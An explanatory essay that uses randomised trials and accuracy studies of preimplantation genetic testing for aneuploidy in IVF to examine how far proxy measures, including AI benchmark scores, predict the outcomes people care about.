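# Choosing by a Proxy: What Embryo-Selection Trials Imply for Choosing AI Models by Benchmark Score

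## Choosing embryos and choosing AI models by a stand-in measure

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), the fertilisation of eggs in a laboratory, often gives a patient several embryos, and the clinic must choose which to transfer to the womb first. Many clinics now take a few cells from each embryo and count the chromosomes, because embryos with the wrong number seldom become babies. But most randomised trials have found that the test does not raise the share of patients who have a baby.

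People who choose AI models are in a similar position. A company that wants a model to write software or answer customers can seldom try every candidate on the real work for a year, so it looks at benchmarks instead, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers also use benchmarks to decide which version of a model to keep. If a plausible test of embryo quality did not lead to more babies, should companies and developers distrust benchmark scores?

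Both groups rely on a proxy, which they measure in place of the outcome they care about because the proxy is quicker or cheaper to measure. The outcome is a live birth for the patient and a task done well in real use for the company.

### From egg collection to transfer

An IVF cycle usually starts with hormones that make the ovaries ripen several eggs at once. A doctor collects the eggs with a needle, and the laboratory mixes them with sperm. The HFEA's *In vitro fertilisation (IVF)*, a guide from the UK's fertility regulator, explains that the embryos then grow for two to six days, which helps the embryologist pick the strongest. An embryo that survives to about day five is called a blastocyst and has an outer layer, which forms the placenta, and an inner group of cells, which forms the baby.

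Clinics normally transfer one embryo and freeze the other good ones, because transferring two makes twins or triplets more likely, which carry health risks. If the first transfer fails, the clinic thaws the next embryo and tries again. Ranking therefore only changes the order in which embryos are tried, while discarding an embryo means it will never be tried.

Embryologists usually choose embryos by grading their form (morphology) under a microscope. *Clinical evaluation and predictive model development of AI-based non-invasive embryo selection* lists the usual features: the number and symmetry of the cells, the amount of fragmentation, how far the blastocyst has expanded, and the look of its inner cells and outer layer. According to Dirican (2026), in *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026*, grading by eye is still the most widely used method, but the results depend heavily on who does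 the grading. In one study that Dirican describes, ten experienced embryologists each chose a single day-5 embryo in each of 100 cases, and all ten agreed in only half of the cases. Embryos that look alike can also differ a good deal in their chance of implanting, so clinics had good reason to want a more objective measure.

### Counting chromosomes

Human cells normally carry 46 chromosomes, in 23 pairs. An embryo whose cells have that number is euploid, one whose cells have too many or too few is aneuploid, and one with both kinds of cell is mosaic. Preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy (PGT-A) counts the chromosomes in cells from an embryo. Older papers call it preimplantation genetic screening.

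The biology behind the test is solid. In *Common variation in meiosis genes shapes human recombination phenotypes and aneuploidy risk*, Carioscia, Biddanda and colleagues (2025) examined the test records of 139,419 embryos about five days old and found at least one aneuploid chromosome in 29.8% of them. Roughly nine in ten of the errors involved the mother's chromosomes, and these errors became more common with her age. The University of Melbourne's patient guide, *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy (PGT-A testing) in IVF*, puts the share of aneuploid embryos at 20 to 30% at maternal age 30, more than half after 40, and over 90% at 45 and older.

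Very few aneuploid embryos become babies. Most of the others fail to implant or miscarry. *The chromosomal tightrope in early human development* (Qin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) attributes about half of all miscarriages to aneuploidy. In a talk of the same title, co-author Rajiv McCoy said that more than 30% of embryos are aneuploid at day five, compared with 0.6% at birth.

The argument for testing embryos seems straightforward. Suppose a patient of 41 has four good-looking blastocysts, two of them aneuploid. If their appearance gives no clue, an embryologist who chooses by eye has an even chance of transferring one that is almost sure to fail, and the patient may lose months or go through a miscarriage. If the clinic counts the chromosomes first, it can start with a euploid embryo. The share of American IVF cycles that used genetic testing of embryos rose from 14% in 2014 to 44% in 2019,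 according to *The use of preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy* (2024), an opinion from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine.

The argument omits the fact that testing does not improve any embryo. The HFEA's *Pre-implantation genetic testing for aneuploidy (PGT-A)* classes PGT-A as a selection tool that often leaves fewer embryos to transfer. The University of Melbourne tells patients that PGT-A "is not intended to increase the chance of getting pregnant". It says the aim is to avoid transferring aneuploid embryos, which may mean fewer miscarriages and failed transfers before a patient has a baby.

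Two different procedures have gone by this name, and the evidence on each should be kept separate. In the earlier one, an embryologist removed one cell from an embryo on its third day, when it has about eight. A technician then used fluorescence in situ hybridisation (FISH) to attach glowing probes to particular chromosomes and counted the dots they produced. According to ASRM, laboratories examined 5 to 10 of the 24 kinds of chromosome this way (22 ordinary ones plus X and Y), so they missed errors in the others.

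Testing only one cell was also a weakness, since day-3 embryos are often mosaic and one cell may not represent the rest. A European position statement, *What next for preimplantation genetic screening (PGS)* (2010), named both faults as probable reasons why 11 randomised trials had shown no benefit. Clinics had adopted the procedure well before those results came in. A later commentary, *Preimplantation genetic screening* (2014), described the result as couples "paying more money for a less effective treatment".

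The current version of the test fixes much of this. The embryologist waits until the embryo is a blastocyst of 70 to 150 cells, then takes 3 to 10 cells from the outer layer. A laboratory sequences the DNA and counts all the chromosomes while the embryos stay frozen and the patient waits an extra month or two. "Single-cell test" therefore describes only the old procedure, and an unfavorable trial of the old procedure is weak evidence against the new one. But the clinic still infers the state of the whole embryo from a sample, and the sample comes from cells that will form the placenta, not the baby.

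### What a benchmark score is

For AI models, the proxy is a leaderboard score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a machine-learning benchmark into four parts: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public ranking of models by score. One of their examples is MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A model's score is the share of digits it identifies correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so MNIST no longer separates good models from each other. Benchmarks for large language models often have no training portion, and their tasks may be exam questions or programming problems, but they are scored in much the same way.

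The score is an average over tasks. In the notation of Freiesleben and Zezulka, the error of a model *f* is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $D_e$ is the evaluation set, $x_i$ is a task, $y_i$ is its correct answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the gap between the model's answer and the correct one. If the set has 1,000 questions and the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a model that gets 130 wrong has an error of 0.13, and the leaderboard shows 87%.

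That 87% is also an estimate of how the model would score on an endless supply of questions of the same kind. The estimate is sound if the developer kept the evaluation questions out of training, if the questions are independent draws from one population, and if there are enough of them. With 1,000 questions, random variation in which questions are drawn typically moves a score of 87% by about one percentage point in either direction, so a half-point lead at the top of a leaderboard may be due to chance.

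Benchmarks have long been used to make decisions about AI. DARPA, the American military research agency, adopted shared datasets and scoring in the late 1980s because it could not tell whether the AI projects it paid for were making progress. Researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best existing score. Developers can use scores to compare designs and training settings, and buyers can use a leaderboard to narrow a long list of models. But a buyer needs a model for one particular job, and the scores often describe a general-purpose model.

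Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish interpreting a score from acting on it. Someone may be right about what a score means and still be wrong to choose by it, because the choice needs its own justification. The rule for choosing has to reflect what the chooser values, be fair across the groups it affects, and not produce bad side effects that another rule would avoid. In one of their examples, energy providers use models that forecast sun and wind to decide when to run fossil-fuel backup. A model with the lowest average error on a weather benchmark could still be the worse choice if its few large errors fall on the evenings when demand peaks.

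### Predictive validity

Psychologists have long faced this problem because employers use test scores to select job candidates. An employer needs to know, among other things, the test's predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts a separate outcome measured later or elsewhere.

For embryos, the proxy is the PGT-A result and the outcome is a live birth. The test has high predictive validity if embryos with a euploid result become babies far more often than embryos with an aneuploid one. For a software company comparing AI coding models, the proxy is the share of programming tasks each model solves on a benchmark, and the outcome is how much working software the company's teams ship with that model. The benchmark has high predictive validity if teams ship more with the models that score higher.

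Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts an outcome. Whether people benefit from choosing by that measure also depends on what they would have chosen without it, what measuring costs them, and what they do with the candidates that score badly.

### Why trials are randomised

ASRM reports American registry figures from 2019 that make PGT-A look very effective. Among patients under 35, embryos implanted 62.7% of the time with testing and 54% without. Among patients 43 and over, the rates were 53.7% and 7.4%. The sevenfold difference in the older group is hard to dismiss, and a clinic that showed a patient these numbers would be quoting them accurately.

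Patients who choose PGT-A differ from those who don't, because testing appeals more to people with embryos to spare. ASRM describes a study of patients aged 38 to 44 in which 106 of 414 withdrew their consent to PGT-A after learning how many of their eggs had fertilised. Most of those who withdrew had fewer than five fertilised eggs. The patients who went on to test therefore had better prospects even before testing.

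The implantation rate also leaves out patients who have no transfer, because it covers only transferred embryos. If a 43-year-old patient's embryos all test aneuploid, she has no transfer and isn't counted in the figures for tested patients. A similar patient who skips the test has transfers, and the failed ones count in the figures for untested patients. This would produce a gap between the two rates even if testing had not given any patient an extra baby.

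A randomised trial deals with the first problem by assigning patients to testing at random. With enough patients, the two groups are similar on average in age, number of eggs, and unrecorded factors. To deal with the second problem, researchers count every patient in the group she was assigned to, even if she had no embryo to transfer. This is called intention-to-treat analysis. If one group then has more babies than chance would explain, the policy of testing is the cause.

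A trial's comparison covers the whole policy, including embryos that the biopsy damages, embryos that do not survive thawing (2 to 5%, according to the University of Melbourne) and good embryos that clinics discard after a wrong result. A correlation between test results and births leaves most of that out. However, a trial alone does not show which part of the policy helped or harmed, and its result applies most directly to the kind of patient who took part. ASRM criticises several PGT-A trials for randomising only patients who already had good blastocysts, because some patients who start a cycle hoping to test will have none.

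Evidence linking high-scoring AI models to good results at work is open to the same doubt as the registry figures. A company that buys the top model on the leaderboard may also have better engineers and more money to spend on setup, and it might have done well with the fifth-place model. The closest match to a PGT-A trial would randomly assign half of a group of companies to choose a model by benchmark score and half to choose however they otherwise would, then compare the work they got done. A trial that gives some workers an AI model and others none instead measures the value of having a model at all, which can be high even if benchmark scores are a poor way to choose one.

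## Randomised trials of genetic testing of embryos

The University of Melbourne's patient guide, compiled with the Cochrane network of medical reviewers, lists more than twenty randomised trials of PGT-A and its predecessor. Their results are hard to average because embryologists took different cells, laboratories counted different sets of chromosomes, and some teams recorded only the outcome of the first transfer while others followed patients for a year. Many of the later trials address a criticism of an earlier one, so this section describes the main trials roughly in the order in which the test developed.

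### One cell and a handful of chromosomes

In 2007 a multicentre team reported a double-blind trial of the old day-3 procedure in 408 women aged 35 to 41, an age at which IVF works poorly and doctors had hoped testing would help. Each woman could have up to three IVF cycles. In the tested group 49 of 206 women (24%) had a baby, against 71 of 202 (35%) in the untested group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates, meaning the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, was 0.50 to 0.92. The whole interval is below 1, the value that would mean no difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

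A useless but harmless test would have left the two rates about equal. There were eleven fewer births per hundred women with testing, so clinics must have damaged embryos, passed over good ones, or both. Defenders of testing blamed the embryologists' technique, according to *Report of PGDIS Task Group on status of PGT-A* (Leigh, Scott and colleagues, 2026), which makes the case for the modern test on behalf of an international society of embryo-testing specialists. But the report also cites an experiment in which removing a cell on day 3 cut an embryo's chance of implanting by nearly 40%, which suggests that the procedure itself was at fault.

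Staessen, Verpoest and colleagues (2008), in *Preimplantation genetic screening does not improve delivery rate*, tried FISH on seven chromosomes in women under 36. They planned to recruit 447 couples per group but stopped at 120 for futility, meaning that the results so far gave little hope of finding a benefit by continuing. Both groups had a birth rate of 30.8%. With so few couples, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 11.7 percentage points worse to 11.7 points better, so the equal rates are not conclusive. The run of similar results across trials is stronger evidence, as ASRM counts only one randomised trial of this early approach that showed any benefit.

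### Polar bodies and the first full counts

One way to avoid harming the embryo is to test the egg's polar bodies instead. These are two tiny cells that the egg sheds as it matures and is fertilised, and they carry the chromosomes it does not keep. If a polar body has one chromosome too many, the egg probably has one too few. The method misses errors that come from the sperm or arise after fertilisation, but most whole-chromosome errors come from the egg.

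*Preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy by microarray analysis of polar bodies* (Verpoest, Staessen and colleagues, 2018) reports ESTEEM, a trial of this method in 396 women aged 36 to 40. Within a year, 50 of the 205 women in the tested group and 45 of the 191 in the untested group had a baby, about 24% in each group. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 7.6 percentage points lower with testing to 9.2 points higher.

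The tested women were 19% less likely than the control group to have any transfer and about half as likely to miscarry. The researchers counted this as a clinical benefit but left open whether it outweighs the cost and the extra laboratory work. One weakness is that the tested group received less treatment than the plan allowed, because only 11 of the 32 women whose eggs all tested aneuploid took the second cycle the trial offered them.

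Meanwhile other teams had moved to testing blastocysts, and their first results were very encouraging. ASRM describes a pilot trial from 2012 with 112 patients under 35, in which 69.1% of transfers led to a continuing pregnancy with testing, compared with 41.7% without. In a second trial, 61 of the 72 patients whose embryos were tested (84.7%) had a delivery, compared with 56 of the 83 whose embryos were not (67.5%). Clinics understandably took notice of such large differences in randomised trials.

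Neither trial resembles current practice very closely. Both teams randomised patients with good prospects and transferred fresh embryos rather than frozen ones. In the second trial, most patients received two embryos at once, and around half of the pregnancies were twins. Both teams also judged success by the first transfer, so the results left out any later pregnancies from the frozen embryos that untested patients still had.

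The clinic behind the second trial also ran a narrower trial of whether one euploid embryo could replace two untested ones. Pregnancy rates were similar, at 60.7% with one tested embryo and 65.1% with two untested ones. None of the pregnancies in the tested group was multiple, compared with 53% in the untested group. Transferring one tested embryo is therefore safer than transferring two untested ones, but a clinic can get most of that safety gain without testing by transferring one untested embryo at a time.

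### STAR: 34 clinics and a result that depends on age

The STAR trial of 2019 tested whether the early successes would hold up outside a few specialised centres. It involved 34 clinics and nine genetics laboratories, and randomised 661 women aged 25 to 40 who had at least two blastocysts fit for biopsy. According to ASRM, 41.8% of the women assigned to testing were still pregnant at 20 weeks, compared with 43.5% of the women whose embryologist chose the embryo by appearance. STAR covered only one transfer per woman.

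When the researchers split the women by age, testing looked better for the older ones. Among women aged 35 to 40, 51% of transfers in the tested group led to a continuing pregnancy, against 37% in the control group. The difference was statistically significant per transfer, but not when the researchers counted every woman assigned to each group. They also made this split after the main analysis, which raises the risk of finding a pattern that is only noise. Still, the result fits the biology, since older women have more aneuploid embryos to avoid, and it was a good reason to run another trial in older women.

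Leigh and colleagues object that STAR was too small. It was designed to detect a gain of ten percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. They also object that the clinics did not transfer mosaic embryos, which left some tested patients with no embryo to transfer. Both points are fair, and the group knows the trial well, since STAR's lead author, Santiago Munné, co-wrote their report. ASRM adds that the share of embryos classified as euploid varied widely between laboratories, so a patient's result may have depended partly on which laboratory tested her samples.

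### The largest trial

Yan, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Live Birth with or without Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy*, followed patients beyond the first transfer. They recruited 1,212 women aged 20 to 37 (average 29) at 14 centres in China, all with at least three good-quality blastocysts from their first IVF cycle. In the tested group, embryologists tested the three best-looking blastocysts and transferred the euploid ones one at a time. In the other group, they chose up to three blastocysts by appearance and transferred them one at a time. The main outcome was the cumulative live-birth rate, here the share of all women assigned to a group who had a baby from these transfers within a year of randomisation.

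That rate was 77.2% with testing (468 of 606 women) and 81.8% without (496 of 606). It was 4.6 percentage points higher without testing, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 9.2 points.

The "P<0.001" that the paper prints right after this difference comes from a test of non-inferiority. The trial was designed to show that conventional IVF is not worse than IVF with testing by more than a stated margin, which the researchers set at seven percentage points. The P value is the probability of seeing a result at least this favourable to conventional IVF if testing really raised the birth rate by seven points. It does not measure how strong the evidence is that testing reduces births.

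A rough calculation from the published counts shows how different the two questions are. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one such trial to another, is about 2.3 points. Writing the difference as testing minus no testing, its distance from a seven-point gain and its distance from zero, both in standard errors, are

$$\frac{-4.6 - 7}{2.3} \approx -5.0 \qquad\qquad \frac{-4.6 - 0}{2.3} \approx -2.0$$

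The result is five standard errors from a seven-point gain, which is why the P value is tiny. It is only two standard errors from no difference, which corresponds to a P value just under 0.05. The trial therefore gives strong evidence against a large gain under its own rules, and borderline evidence of a loss.

Those rules also put the tested group at a disadvantage. Women in this group had about seven good embryos on average, but the embryologists tested only three. A woman with one euploid embryo among her three had one transfer that counted, while a woman in the other group could have three. The first woman probably had several more frozen embryos, which the clinic would have tested in ordinary practice. The team also ruled out mosaic embryos, which made up 11.7% of those tested, even though some become healthy babies.

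The researchers later counted births from all transfers and all other conceptions within the year. The rates were 85.3% with testing and 82.5% without, a difference that was not significant. The deficit disappears when women can use the rest of their embryos, so the cap of three probably caused much of it. The analysis was unplanned, so it is weak evidence that testing helps, but it is a good reason not to quote the 4.6 points as the harm done by PGT-A.

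Pregnancy losses did fall. Among women with a positive pregnancy test, 8.7% in the tested group later lost a clinical pregnancy, against 12.6% in the other group. These figures exclude the earliest losses, which only a hormone test detects. The tested group had 26 fewer losses, but it also had 45 fewer women who became pregnant and 28 fewer who had a baby.

The UK regulator's account of this trial differs from the paper. In the minutes of its expert committee, HFEA (2023) recorded that, with testing, births after the first transfer were more common and the time to a conception leading to a birth was "significantly longer". NICE's *Pre-implantation genetic testing for aneuploidy as a fertility treatment add-on* (2026), the evidence review behind a guideline for England, repeats both statements. Yan and colleagues report no significant difference in births after the first transfer and a similar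 time to birth (on average, 12.5 months with testing and 12.4 without). The paper is the better authority on its own data, so this trial should not count as evidence that testing speeds up or delays a birth.

### Two trials from 2025

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy versus no genetic testing*, studied 450 couples at four centres in China who needed treatment for severe male infertility. They too allowed up to three transfers within a year. In the tested group, 136 of 225 couples (60.4%) had a baby, compared with 137 of 225 (60.9%) in the untested group. Given chance variation, the true difference could be as large as about nine percentage points in either direction.

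Testing had a much clearer effect on pregnancy loss. Over the whole trial, 11.1% of the tested group and 22.7% of the untested group lost a pregnancy, and the gap was already there after the first transfer (5.8% against 19.1%). As in the larger Chinese trial, the tested group had 26 fewer losses and no extra births.

The other trial's results, by contrast, favoured testing. Beebeejaun, Bakalova and colleagues (2025), in *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy Versus Morphological Selection in Women Aged 35–42*, ran a pilot with 100 women at King's College Hospital in London, designed to address complaints about the earlier trials. The patients were older, the embryologists tested every blastocyst, and the clinic could transfer embryos with a low level of mosaicism. After up to three transfers, 36 of the 50 women whose embryos were tested (72%) had a baby, compared with 26 of the 50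 whose embryos were not (52%).

A gain of 20 points would be enormous if real. The unadjusted P value was 0.04, but adjusting for differences in age, weight, earlier births and the cause of infertility raised it to 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.26, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 5.60, so the data fit anything from a slight harm to a huge benefit. The comparison also mixed the effects of testing and freezing, because tested women had frozen transfers while most of the others had a fresh one first. If avoiding aneuploid embryos explained the extra births, we would expect fewer miscarriages with testing. There were six with testing and four without in this trial, but these numbers are far too small to settle the question.

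The researchers studied whether a full trial was feasible and concluded that it was, although recruitment would be difficult. Of the reasons women gave for not taking part, 19% were that they preferred to pay for the test privately, which would have guaranteed that they got it.

### Births per transfer and births per patient

Supporters and critics of PGT-A often cite the same data, and much of their disagreement comes from what they divide by. For a single round of transfers, the relation is

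$$\frac{\text{births}}{\text{patients}} = \frac{\text{patients with a transfer}}{\text{patients}} \times \frac{\text{births}}{\text{patients with a transfer}}$$

Testing tends to raise the success rate per transfer but lower the share of patients who reach a transfer, since some end up with no embryo to transfer. In STAR, 83% of women in the tested group reached a transfer, compared with 95% of the others, and this difference cancelled the small advantage per transfer.

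A trial in women aged 38 to 41, which ASRM also describes, shows how much the result can depend on how births are counted. Embryologists tested a single cell removed from each embryo on day 3, and the birth rate per transfer was more than twice as high in the tested group. Only 68% of tested patients had a transfer, against 95% of the others, so the advantage per cycle was smaller, though still significant. Untested patients then narrowed the gap by using their frozen embryos. With births from frozen embryos over the following six months included, the rates were 37% with testing and 33.3% without, and the difference was no longer significant.

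The most extreme example comes from registry data. *Real-world evidence shows no consensus on PGT-A effectiveness depending on outcome denominator* (Franco, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) used Latin American clinic records from 2020 to 2022 to calculate birth rates per transfer and per cycle from the same births. With testing, the birth rate was higher per transfer but lower per cycle.

| Data | Outcome | Per transfer: tested, untested | Per patient or cycle: tested, untested |
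|---|---|---|---|
| FISH in women under 36 (Staessen and colleagues) | Births | 43.5%, 41.6% | 30.8%, 30.8% |
| STAR, women aged 25 to 40 (ASRM) | Pregnancies continuing at 20 weeks | 50%, 46% | 41.8%, 43.5% |
| Day-3 trial, women aged 38 to 41 (ASRM) | Births before later frozen transfers | 52.9%, 24.2% | 36%, 21.9% |
| Latin American registry, not randomised (Franco and colleagues) | Births | 41%, 34% | 17%, 24% |

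Patients chose whether to test, so the registry row does not establish that testing leads to seven fewer births per hundred cycles. Still, the row shows that a clinic and its critics can quote accurate figures from the same registry and reach opposite verdicts.

*Conflicting Conclusions in PGT-A* (Pasotti, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) pooled eleven studies and found the same pattern. In studies that counted births per transfer, births were 21% more frequent with testing (confidence interval 5% to 40%). In studies that counted them per cycle started or per egg collection, the increase was 4% and not statistically significant.

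This review's two numbers are unreliable, although people often use them to summarise the problem. The review combines randomised and non-randomised studies, and its two groups contain different studies, so differences between their patients could explain part of the gap. The "per cycle" group also includes 382 births among 576 tested women from the trial by Yan and colleagues, although that trial assigned 606 women to testing and reported 468 cumulative births. The smaller figures appear to come from first transfers, which would put them in the wrong group. The trials that report both rates for the same patients are better evidence.

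For someone deciding whether to pay for the test, the rate per patient over all transfers is the closest measure of her chance of having a baby. The rate per transfer also matters to her, because each failed transfer costs money, takes time and causes distress. It reflects the burden of treatment, and it misleads when a clinic presents it as the chance of success.

### How medical bodies read the trials

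The University of Melbourne's summary, updated in January 2026, calls the effect on cumulative births "unclear". It draws on three trials with 1,762 participants, the same total as the two Chinese trials and the London pilot combined. The reviewers rate this evidence as very low quality because the results vary and are imprecise, most participants were young, and the trials did not test and follow all the embryos. They exclude FISH, day-3 biopsy and polar-body testing because Australian clinics no longer use these methods.

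The reviewers are more confident about miscarriage after the first transfer. Seven trials with 2,896 participants suggest that testing leads to about three fewer miscarriages per hundred people, and the reviewers rate that evidence as moderate quality. They also report that testing may lower the overall chance of getting pregnant by about nine per hundred. A table in the largest trial's paper also shows a lower cumulative pregnancy rate with testing (83.3%) than without (91.7%), although ASRM says that trial found no decrease.

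For most patients, the HFEA rates PGT-A red for improving the chance of a baby, a rating it uses when there are safety concerns or evidence that a treatment may reduce success. It rates the test green for reducing miscarriage. For older women, it rates the test grey for both outcomes because there is too little good evidence to judge.

The red rating was a judgement call. In *Add-ons rating review*, a paper for the committee, Lockwood (2023) reported that the outside reviewer thought the largest trial looked definitive but was only one study. The reviewer offered the committee a choice between red and black, the rating for no effect. Given how the cap on embryos affected that trial, black would have been easier to defend on the birth data alone. The committee also set ESTEEM aside because testing polar bodies is a different kind of intervention, which left it with no good trial in older women.

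In March 2026, NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for England, recommended that clinics not offer PGT-A to improve birth rates. Its committee said it could not use the largest trial because embryologists had tested fewer than half of the available embryos. But the committee did no new systematic review and relied on the HFEA's ratings, which are based mainly on that same trial. This weakens its reasoning, but the recommendation still holds because it is based on the lack of a demonstrated benefit and does not require proof of harm.

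NICE is less convinced than the HFEA about miscarriage. It says that the confidence intervals in the studies the HFEA considered all included the possibility of no effect. In the largest trial, however, the interval for clinical losses narrowly excludes that possibility. NICE also mentions newer evidence that might show a benefit, and the trial in severe male infertility, published after the HFEA's review, gives much clearer evidence on miscarriage.

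In a 2024 opinion, before both 2025 trials, ASRM concluded that nobody had demonstrated the value of PGT-A as a routine test for all patients and that its effect on miscarriage was unclear. ASRM acknowledged that the test might benefit older women, especially those who still produce many eggs.

Leigh and colleagues make the opposing case on behalf of the Preimplantation Genetic Diagnosis International Society (PGDIS). They concede the main point about births, that "PGT-A cannot improve the outcomes for a stimulation cycle". But they argue that critics judge the test by the wrong outcome, because its purpose is to make each transfer more likely to work. Equal cumulative births, in their view, suggest that the biopsy does no harm. In the largest trial, the untested group needed 117 more second and third transfers than the tested group. They also argue that clinics profit from failed transfers,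 so a clinic that rejects testing has a financial motive too.

This is a reasonable case for offering the test to some patients. Leigh and colleagues estimate that for younger patients the test breaks even when testing one embryo costs about 16% as much as a transfer. At the average American transfer price they cite, $6,395, the limit would be roughly $1,000 per embryo.

Their argument is weaker where they explain away the unfavorable trials. They blame any clinic's lack of improvement from testing on its own poor embryology or biopsy technique. On that view, no trial could count against the test. A patient also can't buy the test apart from the clinic that performs it, so if ordinary clinics lose the benefit through ordinary mistakes, the estimate of what testing will do for her should include that loss.

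### Where this leaves patients

No trial has shown that PGT-A gives most patients a better chance of having a baby. A small gain is still possible, because the trials are not precise enough to rule out a difference of a few percentage points in either direction. Also, none of the large trials tested all of a patient's embryos and then followed her until she had used them up. The large gains suggested by early trials and registry figures are very unlikely for young women with several good embryos, who were most of the participants.

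The evidence for testing is better on miscarriage. Both large trials that followed women through several transfers found fewer miscarriages with testing, and so did ESTEEM, which used a different method. A patient who has already had miscarriages might reasonably pay for testing to reduce her risk of another, even if her chance of having a baby stays the same.

Older women have the strongest biological reason to test, but the evidence for them is limited. ESTEEM found no extra births, the day-3 trial found an advantage that faded once frozen embryos were counted, and both used methods that clinics have mostly given up. The later analysis of STAR and the London pilot are more encouraging, but neither is strong enough to rely on. The London pilot also randomised only women with at least three good embryos on day 3. Another 32 women who had agreed to take part had too few, and they were older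 on average than those randomised. There is almost no randomised evidence for a woman of 41 with one or two embryos.

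## Accuracy studies: why a test that predicts failure may not add births

Most of the trials found no increase in births, which is odd if PGT-A identifies embryos that are almost sure to fail. The test may often be wrong, leading clinics to discard good embryos. Or it may usually be right, but avoiding bad embryos helps patients less than one would expect. To find out how often the test is right, researchers have transferred embryos without knowing their test results.

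### Blind transfers

Clinic records can't show how reliable an aneuploid result is, because clinics rarely transfer embryos with that result and so don't learn whether they would have become babies. *Evidence-Based Reporting in Preimplantation Genetic Testing (PGT)* (Poli, Picchetta and colleagues, 2025) recommends a non-selection study instead. An embryologist takes cells from the embryos, then uses appearance to choose which one to transfer. The laboratory either waits to analyse the cells or keeps the result secret until the transfer has succeeded or failed. The researchers then compare each result with the embryo's outcome.

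In *A multicenter, prospective, blinded, nonselection study evaluating the predictive value*, Tiegs, Tao and colleagues (2021) followed 402 patients through 484 single transfers of frozen blastocysts, without using the test results to choose them. According to Poli and colleagues, none of the 102 embryos with an aneuploid result led to a birth. Of the 312 with a euploid result, 202 (65%) led to a lasting pregnancy or a healthy baby. The true birth rate after an aneuploid result could still be above zero. If it were 3%, 102 transfers would produce no births about one time in twenty. The patients had fairly good prospects, because the researchers excluded couples with repeated miscarriages and women with few developing eggs.

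Other studies found similar results. Capalbo, Poli and colleagues (2022), in *On the reproductive capabilities of aneuploid human preimplantation embryos*, reviewed transfers of uniformly aneuploid embryos, in which every cell has the error. Across five studies, Poli and colleagues count 353 such embryos, of which 51 implanted. Of those, 44 miscarried and seven led to a live birth, so the test correctly predicted failure 98% of the time. Four of the seven births came from a 2012 study that used an older laboratory method.

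Many of these embryos fail only after a pregnancy has begun. Leigh and colleagues report that 40% of the aneuploid embryos in the study by Tiegs and colleagues started a pregnancy. All of those pregnancies were lost, 42% of them very early and the rest as clinical miscarriages. A clinic that doesn't transfer such embryos spares patients those losses, which is consistent with the lower miscarriage rates in the trials.

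Tests sometimes reject viable embryos. Progress Educational Trust's *Healthy twins born from uniformly aneuploid embryos* describes a 42-year-old woman at Stanford who chose to have three embryos transferred even though the test had labelled them all uniformly aneuploid. She gave birth to healthy twin girls with normal chromosomes.

Researchers can also check a result by testing the embryo again. Bacal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the diagnostic accuracy*, pooled 40 studies that compared a biopsy with the whole embryo or with its inner cells, which form the baby. Retesting confirmed 89.2% of aneuploid results and 94.2% of euploid ones. The aneuploid figure varied so much between studies that a new study would be expected to confirm anywhere from 42% to 100% of such results.

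The 89% figure is probably too low for uniform aneuploidy. If 11% of aneuploid results were wrong, and those embryos did as well as the euploid ones in the study by Tiegs and colleagues, about 7% of aneuploid transfers would end in a birth. The 353 transfers would then have produced about 25 babies, but they produced seven. Some of the pooled studies included abnormalities in only part of a chromosome. Retesting often fails to confirm these, so they probably lowered the average.

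Bacal and colleagues also found that only 0.2% of euploid transfers led to a pregnancy or baby that later proved aneuploid. This should reassure patients who worry about having a child with a chromosome condition. But the figure leaves out any wrong euploid results for embryos that never implant, because doctors can't check those embryos' chromosomes.

### Mosaic and segmental results

The test is much less reliable when the count falls between whole numbers. If sequencing suggests 2.4 copies of a chromosome, the laboratory may report the embryo as mosaic, assuming that some of the sampled cells have three copies and others two. But uneven copying of the DNA before sequencing can produce the same reading. Bacal and colleagues report that when researchers retested embryos with a mosaic result, they found mosaic or aneuploid cells in only 52.8% of them.

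Mosaic embryos looked clearly worse than euploid ones in early figures. *Reproductive outcomes of mosaic embryo transfers* (Ottolini, Caroselli and Capalbo, 2026) cites a large 2021 analysis of clinic records in which 37.0% of mosaic transfers led to a birth or continuing pregnancy, compared with 52.3% of euploid transfers. But clinics usually transferred a mosaic embryo only when the patient had no euploid one, so these patients probably had poorer prospects whatever their embryos' test results.

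Blinding removes that problem. *Mosaic human preimplantation embryos and their developmental potential* (2021) describes a trial of 1,190 couples in which researchers reported embryos with up to 50% abnormal cells as euploid and let clinics choose among them by appearance. Ottolini and colleagues give the birth rates as 43.4% for euploid embryos, 42.9% for those with 20 to 30% abnormal cells and 42.0% for those with 30 to 50%. Most of the apparent disadvantage of embryos with some abnormal cells therefore came from which patients received them.

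A much larger blinded study, by Gill and colleagues in 2025, also included embryos that seemed to have 50% or more abnormal cells. Ottolini and colleagues report that 46.5% of these high-level mosaics became babies, compared with 60.0% of euploid embryos. They suspect that many high-level mosaics are really uniformly aneuploid embryos that the test misclassified. They cite a genetic analysis that traced the abnormalities in 43 of 78 such embryos to an error in the egg or sperm.

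That explanation can't be complete. If more than half of the high-level mosaics in the study by Gill and colleagues had been uniformly aneuploid, no more than about 27% should have become babies. The share of misread embryos probably varies a good deal between laboratories.

Gill and colleagues also measured the incremental validity of a mosaic result, meaning what it adds to a forecast beyond the information a clinic already has. They built a model that predicts births from ordinary facts about the patient and embryo, then measured how often it scored an embryo that became a baby higher than one that didn't. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 55.2% of the time without the mosaic result and 55.5% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

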